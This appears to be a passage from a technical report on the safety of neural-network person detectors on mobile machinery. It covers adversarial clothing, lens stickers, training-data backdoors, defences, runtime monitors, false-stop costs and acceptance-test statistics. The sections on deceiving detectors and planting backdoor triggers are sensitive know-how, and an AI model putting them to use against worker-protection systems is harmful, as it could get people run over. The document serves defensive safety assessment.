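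Adding a thermal camera does not necessarily prevent a detector from being deceived. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that deceives detectors that combine visible and thermal images. Its tests covered distances from 2.5 to 20 m and all viewing angles.

### Projected light, shaped objects and lens stickers

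A projector can throw a pattern onto a person or a wall without leaving anything behind. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) cites a projector-based attack on neural networks, but measured success rates against current person detectors seem to be rare. Daylight limits such attacks. A 3,000-lumen projector lighting 2 m² adds 1,500 lux, while direct sunlight provides about 100,000 lux, so the pattern would hardly show on a building site at noon. In a factory hall lit at a few hundred lux, it would be much brighter than its surroundings.

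Printed colours have little effect on a lidar's distance measurements, so an attacker has to change a shape. He might look for a panel or bulky object that gives the person carrying it an outline the network does not recognise. In their review about road vehicles, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, Kim and Kaur (2024) consider lidar data harder to manipulate than images, but report that attacks are becoming more common and more sophisticated.

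One reason is probably that lidar gives the attacker fewer measurements to alter. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 2 degrees apart vertically registers only about 70 points on a person 10 m away, while a camera may record thousands of pixels. A conventional safety scanner would still stop the machine. Physical success rates for shapes that hide people from lidar are hard to find, so nobody can say how they change with distance. A worker carrying a sheet of insulation on his shoulder might accidentally produce a similar effect, and a manufacturer could test that case cheaply.

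An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the person's appearance. *The Translucent Patch* describes a translucent sticker on the lens that made a detector miss stop signs but still recognise other objects. The experiment concerned road signs, but the method may suit parked machines better than cars in traffic, because anyone on the site can reach a loader's camera overnight. A self-test for a covered lens might not detect the sticker, because most of the picture remains usable.

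### Tampered training data

Some attacks start in the training data, before the machine is built. Kim and Kaur describe how an attacker can add a few manipulated examples, each containing a chosen cue called a trigger. For example, someone at a labelling company could put a green triangle on the helmets in 200 of 100,000 site images and delete the "person" labels for the people wearing them. The network may then learn to ignore anyone with a green triangle on their helmet and detect everyone else normally.

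Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor, which is a flaw planted in the network that a particular trigger sets off. When Kramer and colleagues removed people lying down from the training data, one detector became useless at detecting them, but its overall score fell by only four points. A backdoor would not lower the score at all if its trigger appeared in no test image. The attacker also needs no access to the site, and every machine that runs the network would have the same flaw.

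Whether a trigger still works at 10 m, in dust or from behind depends on how varied the manipulated examples were. There are no measured results for physical triggers on machinery, so the size of this risk is unknown. Manufacturers can reduce it by recording who supplied and labelled each image and checking a sample of labels themselves.

### Experiments on machines

Experiments with industrial machines are scarce, and nobody seems to have published one on a forklift. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues report the clearest physical test in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*. They used a UR10e, a common industrial arm designed to work beside people, with a camera on its gripper and YOLOv3 as the detector. The arm had to take a card from a person's hand.

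The team stuck a printed patch on the card. The patch disrupted the detected position in 18 of the 20 trials where that was the only aim. In another 20 trials, the aim was to make the gripper close on the person's hand, and the patch succeeded in 5. The gripper acts only after the position has stayed the same for two seconds, so the patch had to work in many consecutive images.

This shows that a deceived detector can lead to contact with a person. However, the network detected cards, not people, and the attackers knew its parameters. The arm's safety functions, such as its force limit, kept working and protected the person from severe harm. Jia and colleagues do not report success rates by distance, and the camera travels with the gripper.

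In construction, Wen and AbouRizk (2024) tested a helmet classifier in *Interpretation Conflict in Helmet Recognition under Adversarial Attack*. As they added more calculated noise to one picture, the network classified the helmet as a pencil sharpener, then wool, a mitten and a dishrag. They warn that logos, stickers and graffiti could have similar effects, but they altered only a digital image and did not test physical markings.

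Most of the evidence has to come from road scenes and general photographs. The same weakness should affect machine cameras, because their makers can use the same families of detectors and start from the same general training data. Retraining with site images changes the network, so a pattern designed to deceive the original may work less well. But an attacker who obtains the product's network can search for a new pattern that deceives it.

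Machines are in one respect more vulnerable to camouflage than cars, because they have to detect people at shorter distances, where the pattern is easier to make out. The machine in the earlier stopping example has to detect a walking person at 6.95 m, while a car at 60 km/h has to react much further away. In the digital tests, optimised camouflage still hid 72 to 93 per cent of people at about 7 m. Very close to a machine, though, the camera sees people from an unusually steep angle. A camera 3 m above the ground looks down at about 30 degrees on the chest of someone 3 m away, which is the steepest angle that Wang and colleagues tested. At 1.5 m, the angle is almost 50 degrees, which they did not test.

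These rates are also for single images, while a loader may need only one detection to brake. If a pattern made the detector miss an object in 72 per cent of images, and the misses were independent, the detector would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the object at least once in ten images. Misses in successive images are rarely independent, however.

Several cameras around a machine would help against a flat patch, because one of them may see the person from the side. They would help less against clothing with the pattern all around the body, particularly if all the cameras use the same network. An attacker can photograph the background of a fixed site in advance. But an employer, unlike a road authority dealing with pedestrians, can issue the workwear, control who enters and train staff to report strange patterns or stickers.

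### How likely a deliberate attack is

Clothing designed to hide its wearer from a detector may help him avoid a surveillance camera, but beside a wheel loader it puts him at risk of being run over. To hurt somebody else, an attacker would have to get the victim to wear the clothing, or tamper with the camera or the training data. An insider with that access usually has easier ways to cause harm, so deliberately deceptive patterns are probably a minor risk at most workplaces.

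Everyday causes are likely to produce far more misses than deliberate deception. In the site data that Agarwal and colleagues examined, about 2.2 per cent of people were in low postures, and in computer-generated scenes such postures lowered the detection rate by about 17 percentage points. If both figures held on a real site, low postures would cause nearly four extra misses per 1,000 people. About one person in 250 would have to wear clothing that defeats the detector 96 per cent of the time to cause as many.

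Harmless patterns might also hide people by accident, but the evidence is mixed. Random camouflage hid up to 49 per cent of people in the digital side views, but ordinary camouflage had almost no effect in the physical tests by Wang and colleagues. Workers can also defeat any detector, at any distance, by taping over a camera that keeps stopping the machine. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens with person detectors, but reducing false stops probably prevents more injuries than protecting the network against printed patterns.

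The best reason to study attacks is that a deliberate search finds failures that random tests miss. If a dangerous combination of posture, clothing and background occurs in one of 10,000 situations, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. A search can move towards that combination by keeping the changes that lower the detector's confidence score.

*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) applied this idea to six industrial robot workplaces. A simulated person learned to provoke unsafe situations, for instance by reaching around a barrier. The method tested the layout and safety settings rather than a neural network, but a manufacturer could search in the same way for the posture, lighting and workwear most likely to make a detector miss a person. For a loader, this seems more useful than searching for the printed shirt most likely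 to do so, because workers do kneel and wear dirty jackets. The search would not measure how often the failure occurs, so it can't replace a measured miss rate.

### Adversarial training and input filters

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while they train it. For each training image, a program looks for the change that causes the largest error, and the training then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

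θ* = arg min E[max L(θ, x + δ)]

The network's parameters are θ, the permitted change is δ, and L measures the error. The network becomes robust mainly to the kinds of change that the developers permit.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on images that combined small, strong adversarial patches with faint noise over the whole image. Training with patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing made to deceive the detector, and making the patches much larger reduced robustness.

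Input filters search each image for suspicious areas, such as regions with unusually fine detail, and smooth or erase them before the detector sees them. Li and colleagues compared both approaches on Faster R-CNN, using attacks adapted to each defence. The figures are average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100, in digital tests on general photographs and computer-generated people.

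| Defence | No attack | Patch | Repeating pattern on clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Filter that smooths sharp detail (LGS) | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Filter that erases detected patches (SAC) | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Filter that replaces disordered areas (Jedi) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training with faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
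| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The filters gave almost no protection against the clothing attacks, and one made the patch attack more effective. PBCAT did much better and lowered the score by only 0.8 points when there was no attack. On a second set of images without an attack, it scored higher than the undefended detector. However, its protection depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, a newer type, it scored only 16.8 against the repeating pattern.

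Even a small loss of average precision from a defence could matter on a machine that is rarely attacked. Average precision does not convert directly into a miss rate, but if the loss meant eight more misses per 1,000 people, a loader with ten people an hour entering its danger zone would miss one more person every 12.5 hours on average. A manufacturer should measure how such a defence affects the detection of ordinary workers before adopting it.

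Filters can also impair detection when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues dressed computer-generated people in harmless random patterns and found that the SAC filter lowered the detector's average precision from 88.5 to 48.5. The filter may have treated the clothing as an attack and erased part of the person. In the team's physical tests, the filter left the attack's success rate unchanged at 96 per cent.

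The physical tests also show why a defence has to be tested against attacks adapted to it. Adversarial training with faint noise reduced the success rate of clothing made for the undefended detector to 5.5 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues made new clothing for the defended detector, the rate rose to 76.6 per cent. One set of clothes, optimised against several versions of the detector at once, succeeded in at least 64.8 per cent of images against each of the nine defences they tried. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, also found that adapted attacks could largely bypass existing defences.

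Jedi was the best defence against Zhang and colleagues' combined clothing in digital tests, but the real clothes deceived it in 87.5 per cent of images. This is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are sufficient because printing usually weakens attacks. PBCAT detected people in most frames of four real videos, but the clothing came from earlier studies and was not adapted to defeat it. Defences with a mathematical guarantee would withstand adapted attacks, but Li and colleagues note that they so far cover only very small changes. A separate safety scanner already avoids the problem because it does not depend on what a person looks like.

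## Monitoring the sensors and the detector at work

A runtime monitor is a separate system that checks, while the machine works, whether the machine can rely on its sensor data and its detector. It does not improve the detector. It protects people only if a rule links its alarm to a response, such as slowing down, stopping or calling a person, that takes effect before the machine reaches anyone.

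*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that makes a protective stop whenever its camera disconnects, because the camera has no safety rating. On a loader, the same rule would stop the machine if the camera cable tore, but not if the detector missed a person.

### Self-tests and dirty lenses

Self-tests check that each part is running and that its messages arrive intact. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* describes an orchard robot design in which the camera and lidar computers report to a PL e safety controller. The parts monitor one another with heartbeats (regular signals that a part is still running) and checksums (which reveal whether data changed in transit). Both tests can pass while the detection network misses a person, because they don't check whether its output is correct. They can also pass when a camera keeps resending an old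 picture, unless each picture carries a sequence number.

Dirt on the protective cover needs a different test. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists it as a fault that can affect every type of sensor. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested a check for surveillance cameras that raises an alarm when the picture loses its texture or the scene changes abruptly. On one set of recordings, it found about two thirds of the faults it was designed for, but only 1.6 per cent of other faults. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of fault-free video, but that is too little video to rule out a true rate of one every three hours.

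The check would be harder to use on an excavator, because the whole scene changes whenever the machine swings. It would probably also miss mud that blurs only one patch of the picture, because most of the texture stays intact. A trained network might recognise such patches, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) identifies scarce data as the common obstacle even for cars. Machine makers would need their own pictures of mud, plant sap and wet concrete.

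### Comparing sensors and successive frames

If two sensors measure the distance to the same wall and disagree, at least one is wrong. Comparing sensors is less useful for checking whether a person has been missed. When the lidar measures an object 6 m away and the camera's network reports no person, the network may have missed a worker, or the object may be a heap of gravel. An alarm for every such disagreement would keep a loader stopped for much of the day. The sensors can also agree and both be wrong, for example if dust hides the worker from both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a shared sensing or timing failure can invalidate both the decision to move and the planned fallback.

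Tracking software predicts where a person should appear in the next frame. If she vanishes in the middle of an open yard, the detector has probably missed her, and the machine can continue to treat her as present. This memory has to expire eventually, or people who had left would block the machine permanently. In a road example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those five misses leave half a second to react. Tracking also can't help someone the detector has never reported, such as a worker already kneeling when the machine arrives.

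Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to spot misses from the intermediate values that the neural network in a lidar detector for road vehicles calculates over several frames. The detector had missed at least one road user in about 15 per cent of the 6,019 test frames. To catch 95 per cent of those, the monitor also had to flag 76 per cent of the frames without a miss. About 18 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, compared with about 15 per cent if it picked frames at random. A version that used only single frames had to flag 82 per cent of the frames without a miss.

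### Images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an image, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. The method relies on detectors failing mainly on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three standard versions on 2,693 general photographs of people. Their detector found 64.3 per cent of the people across all the photographs, and at most 65.5 per cent in those that raised no alarm. Most of the misses therefore occurred in photographs that raised no alarm. The same is likely on a building site, where workers are often half hidden by objects such as formwork boards.

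Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on the detector's misses. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision network, and a poor match suggests that the detector has missed someone. The detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images this monitor accepted, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The monitor does not locate the missed people, so a machine would have to slow or stop for every rejected image. For photographs in rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. For unfamiliar kinds of image, mostly drawings and other artwork, the average was 34.2 per cent, although the paper's conclusion gives about 85 per cent.

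According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), John Deere's driverless tractor handled the unfamiliar in another way, by stopping for unknown objects. Its network sorted every pixel into ground, sky, trees, large objects or the tractor's own implement. An unusual posture matters less in this design because the network only has to recognise that a person is not ground, although it could still mistake someone lying flat for ground.

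### Confidence scores

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers can calibrate a detector on test data by adjusting its scores, but the calibration often fails in new conditions. If a detector is calibrated in clear air, perhaps only 60 per cent of its boxes with a score of 0.8 would contain a person in dust. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found a road detector overconfident even on familiar data. Combining several networks did not fix this, but adjusting the scores afterwards reduced it.

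Improving a detector's scores does not make it detect the people it misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The paper also points out that a threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new weather. This problem is statistical and not specific to roads, so it applies equally to a loader used in November with a threshold its maker chose in June.

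A detector may produce no box, and therefore no confidence score, for a person it misses completely. Yatbaz and colleagues tried flagging frames whose highest score was low, but this worked worse than chance. They think this is because frames with misses tended to contain more objects, which raised the highest score. By this measure, a frame in which the detector finds three standing workers but misses a fourth who is kneeling would seem especially reliable.

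### Acting on the worst plausible distance

When its measurements are uncertain, a machine can drive more cautiously instead of stopping. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried this with a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. They trained a second network on 5,000 pairs of true and measured states, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, recorded in 20 kinds of weather. This network estimates which true states could have produced a measurement, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If the detector measures a gap of 20 m but the estimates run from 12 to 22 m, the car brakes as if the gap were 12 m.

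The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect measurements, the car was safe in all of them. With the real detectors, it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all those with the five kinds of deliberately extreme weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 (73 per cent). Completion times with the correction were on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect measurements. The study does not compare them with the uncorrected car's times.

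The 73 per cent figure combines very different results for the three controllers. With the same detectors and correction, one steering method was safe in all 15 of its extreme-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6. The correction therefore can't be assessed separately from the machine's steering and brakes.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if, among other conditions, the estimates always include the true state. In their test data, the estimates included it 91.2 per cent of the time, and the researchers attribute all 12 failures to estimates that did not. At ten measurements a second, that rate would mean missing the true state nearly once a second.

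A yard tractor that follows other vehicles could use the method much as a car does, but it suits a reversing loader less well. The simulated car normally had a vehicle ahead of it, so the main uncertainty was the distance to that vehicle. There is usually nobody behind a loader, but if a "no person" result might also mean that the detector missed a worker 3 m away, a loader that always acted on the riskiest possibility would never move.

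### Rules that an engineer can read

Salvi and colleagues tried to predict missed detections from a camera's operating conditions. Their monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. It learned ten groups of similar conditions from 6,127 road images, with one rule per group. The rules are fuzzy, so images can belong to a group to varying degrees. Two groups predicted misses, one of them containing dark images of city streets on clear nights. An engineer can read such a rule and exclude those conditions from the ODD.

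The team then tested the monitor on other images from the remaining conditions. A miss counted as hazardous if it could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The table shows their results, converted to numbers per 10,000 images.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses left | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 15 | 23 | 4,311 |
| Naive Bayes | 22 | 35 | 3,906 |
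| Decision tree | 11 | 38 | 3,956 |
| Neural network | 48 | 9 | 7,686 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 50 | 320 |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but it caught none of the hazardous misses, and random alarms did better. Its advantage is that it rarely intervened unnecessarily, although a monitor that never raised an alarm would do even better on that measure. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little safety left to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions.

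The test was also small, with about 2,300 images and roughly ten hazardous misses. The misses a monitor caught and those it didn't catch should add up to the same total for every monitor, but they don't, so small differences between monitors mean little. The rules look useful for writing an ODD, but the test provides no evidence that they would stop a machine in time.

### What false alarms cost

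A false-alarm rate of one per 10,000 frames would be 500 times lower than the 5 per cent in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. But at ten frames a second, a camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so the machine would still make 3.6 false stops an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift.

Engineers can reduce this by requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours. However, the requirement delays every genuine stop by two frames, or 0.2 s, during which a machine at 3 m/s travels 0.6 m. The delay is longer at lower frame rates. Deere's 2022 tractor processed three frames a second, so two extra frames would take 0.67 s. With the speeds and braking figures from the earlier stopping example, the distance at which the machine has to detect a walking person would grow from 6.95 m to about 10 m. That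 would leave no margin, because the tractor monitored an area extending only about 10 m around it.

The rule also helps less than this suggests, because an object that causes a false alarm, such as a dust cloud or an upright shovel, can stay in view for several frames. If 3.6 false alarms begin every hour and each has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, 64 per cent of them last for at least three frames, and the machine still makes 2.3 false stops an hour. The rule can also reject genuine alarms. If the detector finds a worker in 90 per cent of frames and its misses are independent, it finds him in all of the first three frames only 73 per cent of the time.

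An autonomous forklift for building sites produced similar numbers outdoors. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that the forklift loaded 84 pallets in 303 minutes of autonomous work at one test site and needed 25 interventions. Collision avoidance caused about two thirds of them, roughly 3.3 an hour, and people rarely triggered it. Many of its warnings occurred near the edge of the mapped area. Interventions of all kinds were more frequent in sunshine (5.9 an hour) than in rain (2.5), partly because dust triggered the collision avoidance. The forklift groups lidar points into objects without a trained network, so these figures do not measure a learned detector, but they suggest that several needless stops an hour are realistic even at 6 km/h on a familiar site.

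### When stopping is not enough

Slowing a machine often disrupts work less than stopping it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with two zones like those in the Fraunhofer IKS project. The robot slows to 70 per cent of normal speed when its network detects something only in the outer zone. The system is a research prototype without safety certification.

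A runtime monitor could set a vehicle's speed in a similar way. In the stopping example, if dust cuts the distance at which the detector reliably finds a walking person from 7 m to 3 m, the machine has to slow from 3 m/s to about 1.3 m/s. The monitor would have to estimate that distance, but most of the monitors described above produce only an alarm or a score.

Stopping a machine can itself be dangerous. An excavator that stops while holding a pipe over a trench leaves the pipe hanging above the people in the trench. If a travelling crane stops abruptly from 1 m/s, a load on a 10 m rope swings about 1 m further. A loader that brakes hard downhill with its bucket raised may tip over, and a truck that stops just beyond a blind bend may be hit by the next one.

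Humanoid robots have a similar problem because they have to keep their balance while they stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a monitor that learns to predict whether the robot can stop safely from its present state. An excavator's controller could use the same idea to prevent the machine from swinging a load over a trench while the camera is unreliable. Once the load is over the trench, the excavator may have to lower it somewhere else before it can stop safely. But it must first check that the ground below is clear, and its perception may be the part that has failed.

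### Operators who switch the protection off

The farm news outlet AgUpdate quotes Salah Issa, who directs the University of Illinois's agricultural safety programme, on autonomous tractors that keep stopping without apparent reason. An operator who has to keep going back to check saves no time, he said, and might eventually consider turning off the safety sensors. People already disconnect the switch that stops a mower's engine when the driver leaves the seat. This is Issa's judgement, not a measured rate, but a simple calculation supports it. If a tractor makes 3.6 false stops an hour and each takes the farmer ten minutes, he spends 36 minutes of every hour dealing with them.

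A more sensitive system can protect people less if its false stops lead operators to switch it off. Suppose a change raises the share of people detected from 95 to 99 per cent, but the extra false stops lead operators to switch the system off for a tenth of the working time. The share detected over all working time falls to 89 per cent. Old hardware can add to the problem. Sabanto, which sells an autonomy system for tractors, warns that without its updated cameras, its camera-based detection may produce more false positives or react later.

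### What a remote supervisor can do in time

Remote review shortens each false stop. The idea goes back at least to 2002, when *A System for Semi-Autonomous Tractor Operations* (Stentz, Dima and colleagues) described a tractor that monitored itself to determine when it needed a person and drove 7 km in a Florida orange grove. At Deere in 2022, several people independently reviewed the images after each stop and restarted the tractor if they all agreed that it was a false alarm. This took about 23 seconds. DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) reports that Deere could review the images and restart the tractor without notifying the farmer in real time. At 3.6 false stops an hour, the tractor would lose about 83 seconds an hour.

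Sabanto is testing a feature that lets the customer make this decision. According to Sabanto's *Obstacle Detection Override*, the user opens the live picture from the front camera, which typically takes up to 30 seconds to load, and confirms that the path is safe. The system then ignores existing detections for 60 seconds. Under the instructions, the user is responsible for the decision and must not override if the view is unclear or they have any doubt. A buyer should ask whether someone who steps out from behind an ignored branch counts as a new detection. The front camera may also not show a worker who has walked up to a rear wheel of the stopped tractor.

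In both systems, the tractor has already stopped by the time a person looks at the picture. A remote supervisor can rarely prevent a collision, because a tractor at 3 m/s would travel 90 m while the video loads. The supervisor is also unlikely to notice a missed detection. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping, to decide when to step in, while experts looked for inefficiency or failures. A tractor driving steadily towards a person it has not detected may give no such sign.

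Ten machines with 3.6 false stops an hour each require 36 reviews an hour. One person could finish these in about 14 minutes at 23 seconds each, but could not keep up at two minutes each, because they would take 72 minutes. If a dust storm stopped all ten machines at once, the last would wait 20 minutes at the slower rate. That wait is acceptable for a tractor on level ground but not for an excavator holding a pipe over a trench.

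A supervisor who sees frequent false stops also comes to expect them. If one stop in 300 involves a real person, the supervisor will press "continue" at hundreds of false stops for each real one. Measured response times for one person supervising several working machines are hard to find. A manufacturer who relies on remote review could measure them by occasionally placing a dummy in front of a machine without telling the supervisor.

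## Acceptance tests and what a pass proves

In an acceptance test, testers put people in front of a person detector before it goes into use and count how many it misses. The test fixes the conditions and the result needed for a pass. GS-BAU-71, the DGUV Test principles for person detection systems, is one of the few published tests for learned detectors on mobile machines and has been in force since February 2026. It allows no misses, but it has so few trials that a detector could pass and still miss several people in every 100, even in the good visibility of the test.

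### The German test, step by step

The tester uses a working earth-moving machine with the detector mounted on it, standing still on flat ground throughout. The light must be between 50 lux (about as bright as a dim corridor) and 80,000 lux (close to direct sunlight), with no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. Any brightness in that range is acceptable, so a tester could complete the main trials on one cloudy afternoon. Artificial light needs only a spot check.

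The test area starts 1 m from the machine, where it is 4.5 m wide, and widens at 45 degrees on each side up to 10 m from the sensor. A test person takes up at least 20 positions in it, three of them as close as possible and three as far away as possible. In each position, the person is tested once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once with neither.

In the three closest positions, the person stands facing the sensor, then sideways, then with their back to it. In the other 17, the tester picks two postures at random from six: standing or kneeling, each seen from the front, side or back. Before each trial, the tester covers and then uncovers the sensor, which probably stops the software from using an earlier detection of the person.

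The person then stands in at least ten positions behind something that hides about a third of the body, such as a pillar or a formwork board, again with and without the vest and helmet. To pass, the detector must find the person and trigger a warning in every trial.

A detector could find every person by reporting every object as a person, so the tester also places an upright cylinder in at least ten positions, once covered in a high-visibility colour and once without it. The detector must never report the cylinder as a person. This test should expose a network that has learned to recognise high-visibility vests instead of people.

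The 300-millisecond limit on detection time gets less attention. The tester can take the figure from the maker's documents, and the practical test requires only that the tester perceive no delay. A tester might not notice an extra 0.2 s.

The tester checks detection and warning but not whether the machine stops, so a maker whose detector also applies the brakes needs separate evidence for the braking. The required postures don't include sitting, bending or lying down. Kneeling people are tested only in the open, and the person partly hidden behind a board always stands upright, so the test doesn't cover the worker from the first example, who kneels behind a formwork board. The numbers are minimums and a tester can add trials, so a buyer who cares about this case should ask whether the tester added any for it.

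The test seems a reasonable filter for a warning camera. BG BAU, the accident insurer for the German construction industry, requires a positive assessment before it admits a product to its work safety awards. A detector that missed a quarter of all people would pass 40 independent trials only about once in 100,000 attempts. The test is much weaker at distinguishing a detector that misses one person in 50 from one that misses one in 5,000.

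### Moving machines and failures that go into the manual

DGUV Test modelled its trials on an annex of ISO 16001, the international standard for detection systems on earth-moving machines. The 2017 edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2017), states that no device works perfectly in all situations. It sets the same limit of 300 milliseconds but no maximum for false signals, which "should be minimized". ISO has since confirmed this edition, so it remains current.

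The annex, which also appears in the Czech edition, ISO's *Strojní zařízení pro zemní práce* (2024), covers movement as well. The tester first checks points on a 1 m grid with everything stationary. A person then walks through the area, carries a bag or a large tool, pushes a wheelbarrow, and makes the gestures people use to guide a driver. Next, the machine drives towards a mannequin, and the tester rotates the detector past the mannequin to imitate a swinging excavator. The tester also tilts the sensor to imitate a ramp and puts the mannequin on pedestals up to 1 m high to imitate uneven ground.

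In other respects, the annex is less demanding than the German test. The mannequin always wears a high-visibility jacket and a helmet, and the tests include no one kneeling or hidden. A machine can also comply despite some failures. If the detector misses someone pushing a wheelbarrow, the maker has to record this and describe the limitation in the operator's manual, which the person with the wheelbarrow won't read.

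The tester measures the response time properly, in 50 runs with a laser beam that marks the edge of the detection area. However, only the average has to meet the limit, so a detector that takes 0.2 s in 45 runs and 1 s in the other five passes with an average of 0.28 s.

A separate ISO annex covers systems that detect moving people in a camera image. The test uses a cylinder 1.6 m high with a marked head and feet, which approaches the machine from all four sides at 4 km/h. The camera must not face direct sunlight. The manufacturer of the machine sets the pass criteria, so two products can both comply after meeting quite different requirements.

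### Farm machines and factory trucks

Part 2 of ISO 18497, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), requires makers of driverless and partly automated farm machines to prevent missed, late, wrong and misplaced detections. It lists 18 typical reasons for a missed or late detection, including crops in front of the person, vibration, and other programs slowing down the processor. One reason it lists for a wrong classification is training or validation that did not prepare the model for real conditions. The list is a useful starting point for a test plan, but it doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate.

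Part 4 deals with verification. The final draft, which ISO circulated in April 2024, names five methods: inspection, measurement, testing, simulation and analysis. It requires "appropriate" tests and conditions but sets no number of trials. Its examples of test objects and procedures are in non-binding annexes, and it leaves the details to later standards for particular types of machine.

Japan and France have filled part of this gap with their own test protocols. Piovaccari and colleagues describe a Japanese tractor test with three obstacles in front of the machine and three behind it. The tractor must detect an obstacle, warn people nearby and stop without touching it. Each obstacle comes from ISO 18497 and represents a seated person. The test doesn't distinguish between obstacles and people.

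One part of the French protocol uses the same obstacle, first straight ahead of the robot and then to the side. Another uses a heated dummy of a child, which stands or lies in the field or between orchard rows. The robot has to stop before it or its implement touches the dummy. The heating makes the dummy visible to thermal cameras. In the fog and rain chamber, the testers first do a run without an obstacle, which can show whether the weather alone triggers the detector.

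| Test | Stand-in for a person | Motion | Light and weather | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-BAU-71 | Real person, 1.5 to 1.9 m tall | None | 50 to 80,000 lux, no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke | Warning in every trial |
| ISO 16001, trained detectors | Mannequin or real person | None, then person or machine | 50 to 80,000 lux, no rain, dust, mist or smoke | Stable alarm, with some failures allowed if the manual mentions them |
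| ISO 16001, moving people in camera images | Cylinder 1.6 m high | Cylinder at 4 km/h | 50 to 50,000 lux, no rain, snow, mist or dust | Set by the machine's manufacturer |
| French robot tests | Seated-person obstacle, heated child dummy | Robot drives, but stands still in the chamber | Undisturbed, then fog and rain | Stop before contact |

ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), sets out safety requirements for driverless factory trucks and the means of verifying them. Makers have long tested the scanners on these trucks with plain cylinders, one about as thin as a lower leg and another lying across the truck's path. This is sensible because a scanner that detects a dark cylinder as thin as a leg should also detect a leg.

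This reasoning doesn't work for a neural network, because its score depends on how much an object resembles the people in its training data. A learned detector has to ignore a cylinder in the German test, and could fail the Japanese one because it doesn't recognise the obstacle as a person. Mannequins look more like people, but a network may still score a mannequin higher or lower than a living person in the same place. A maker who tests with mannequins should first compare their scores with those of living people.

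### What no misses in 40 trials means

The trials with a fully visible person in GS-BAU-71 can be counted in more than one way. Twenty positions with two sets of clothing make 40 trials. Counting every posture separately gives nine trials for the three closest positions and 34 for the other 17, a total of 43, which doubles to 86 with the two sets of clothing.

Suppose the detector misses a person with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it misses nobody in n trials is

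(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually look for the miss rate at which this probability is only 5 per cent. A detector with a higher miss rate would have been unlikely to pass, so they call this rate the 95 per cent upper bound. Solving the equation gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The exact bound is 7.2 per cent for 40 trials and 3.4 per cent for 86. The table also gives the probability that a detector that misses one person in 50 will still pass.

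| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 45% |
| 86 | 3.4% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically none |

The first row applies to the partly hidden person, who is tested in ten positions and two sets of clothing. It also applies to the cylinder, so the test can't rule out a detector that mistakes such an object for a person 13 per cent of the time.

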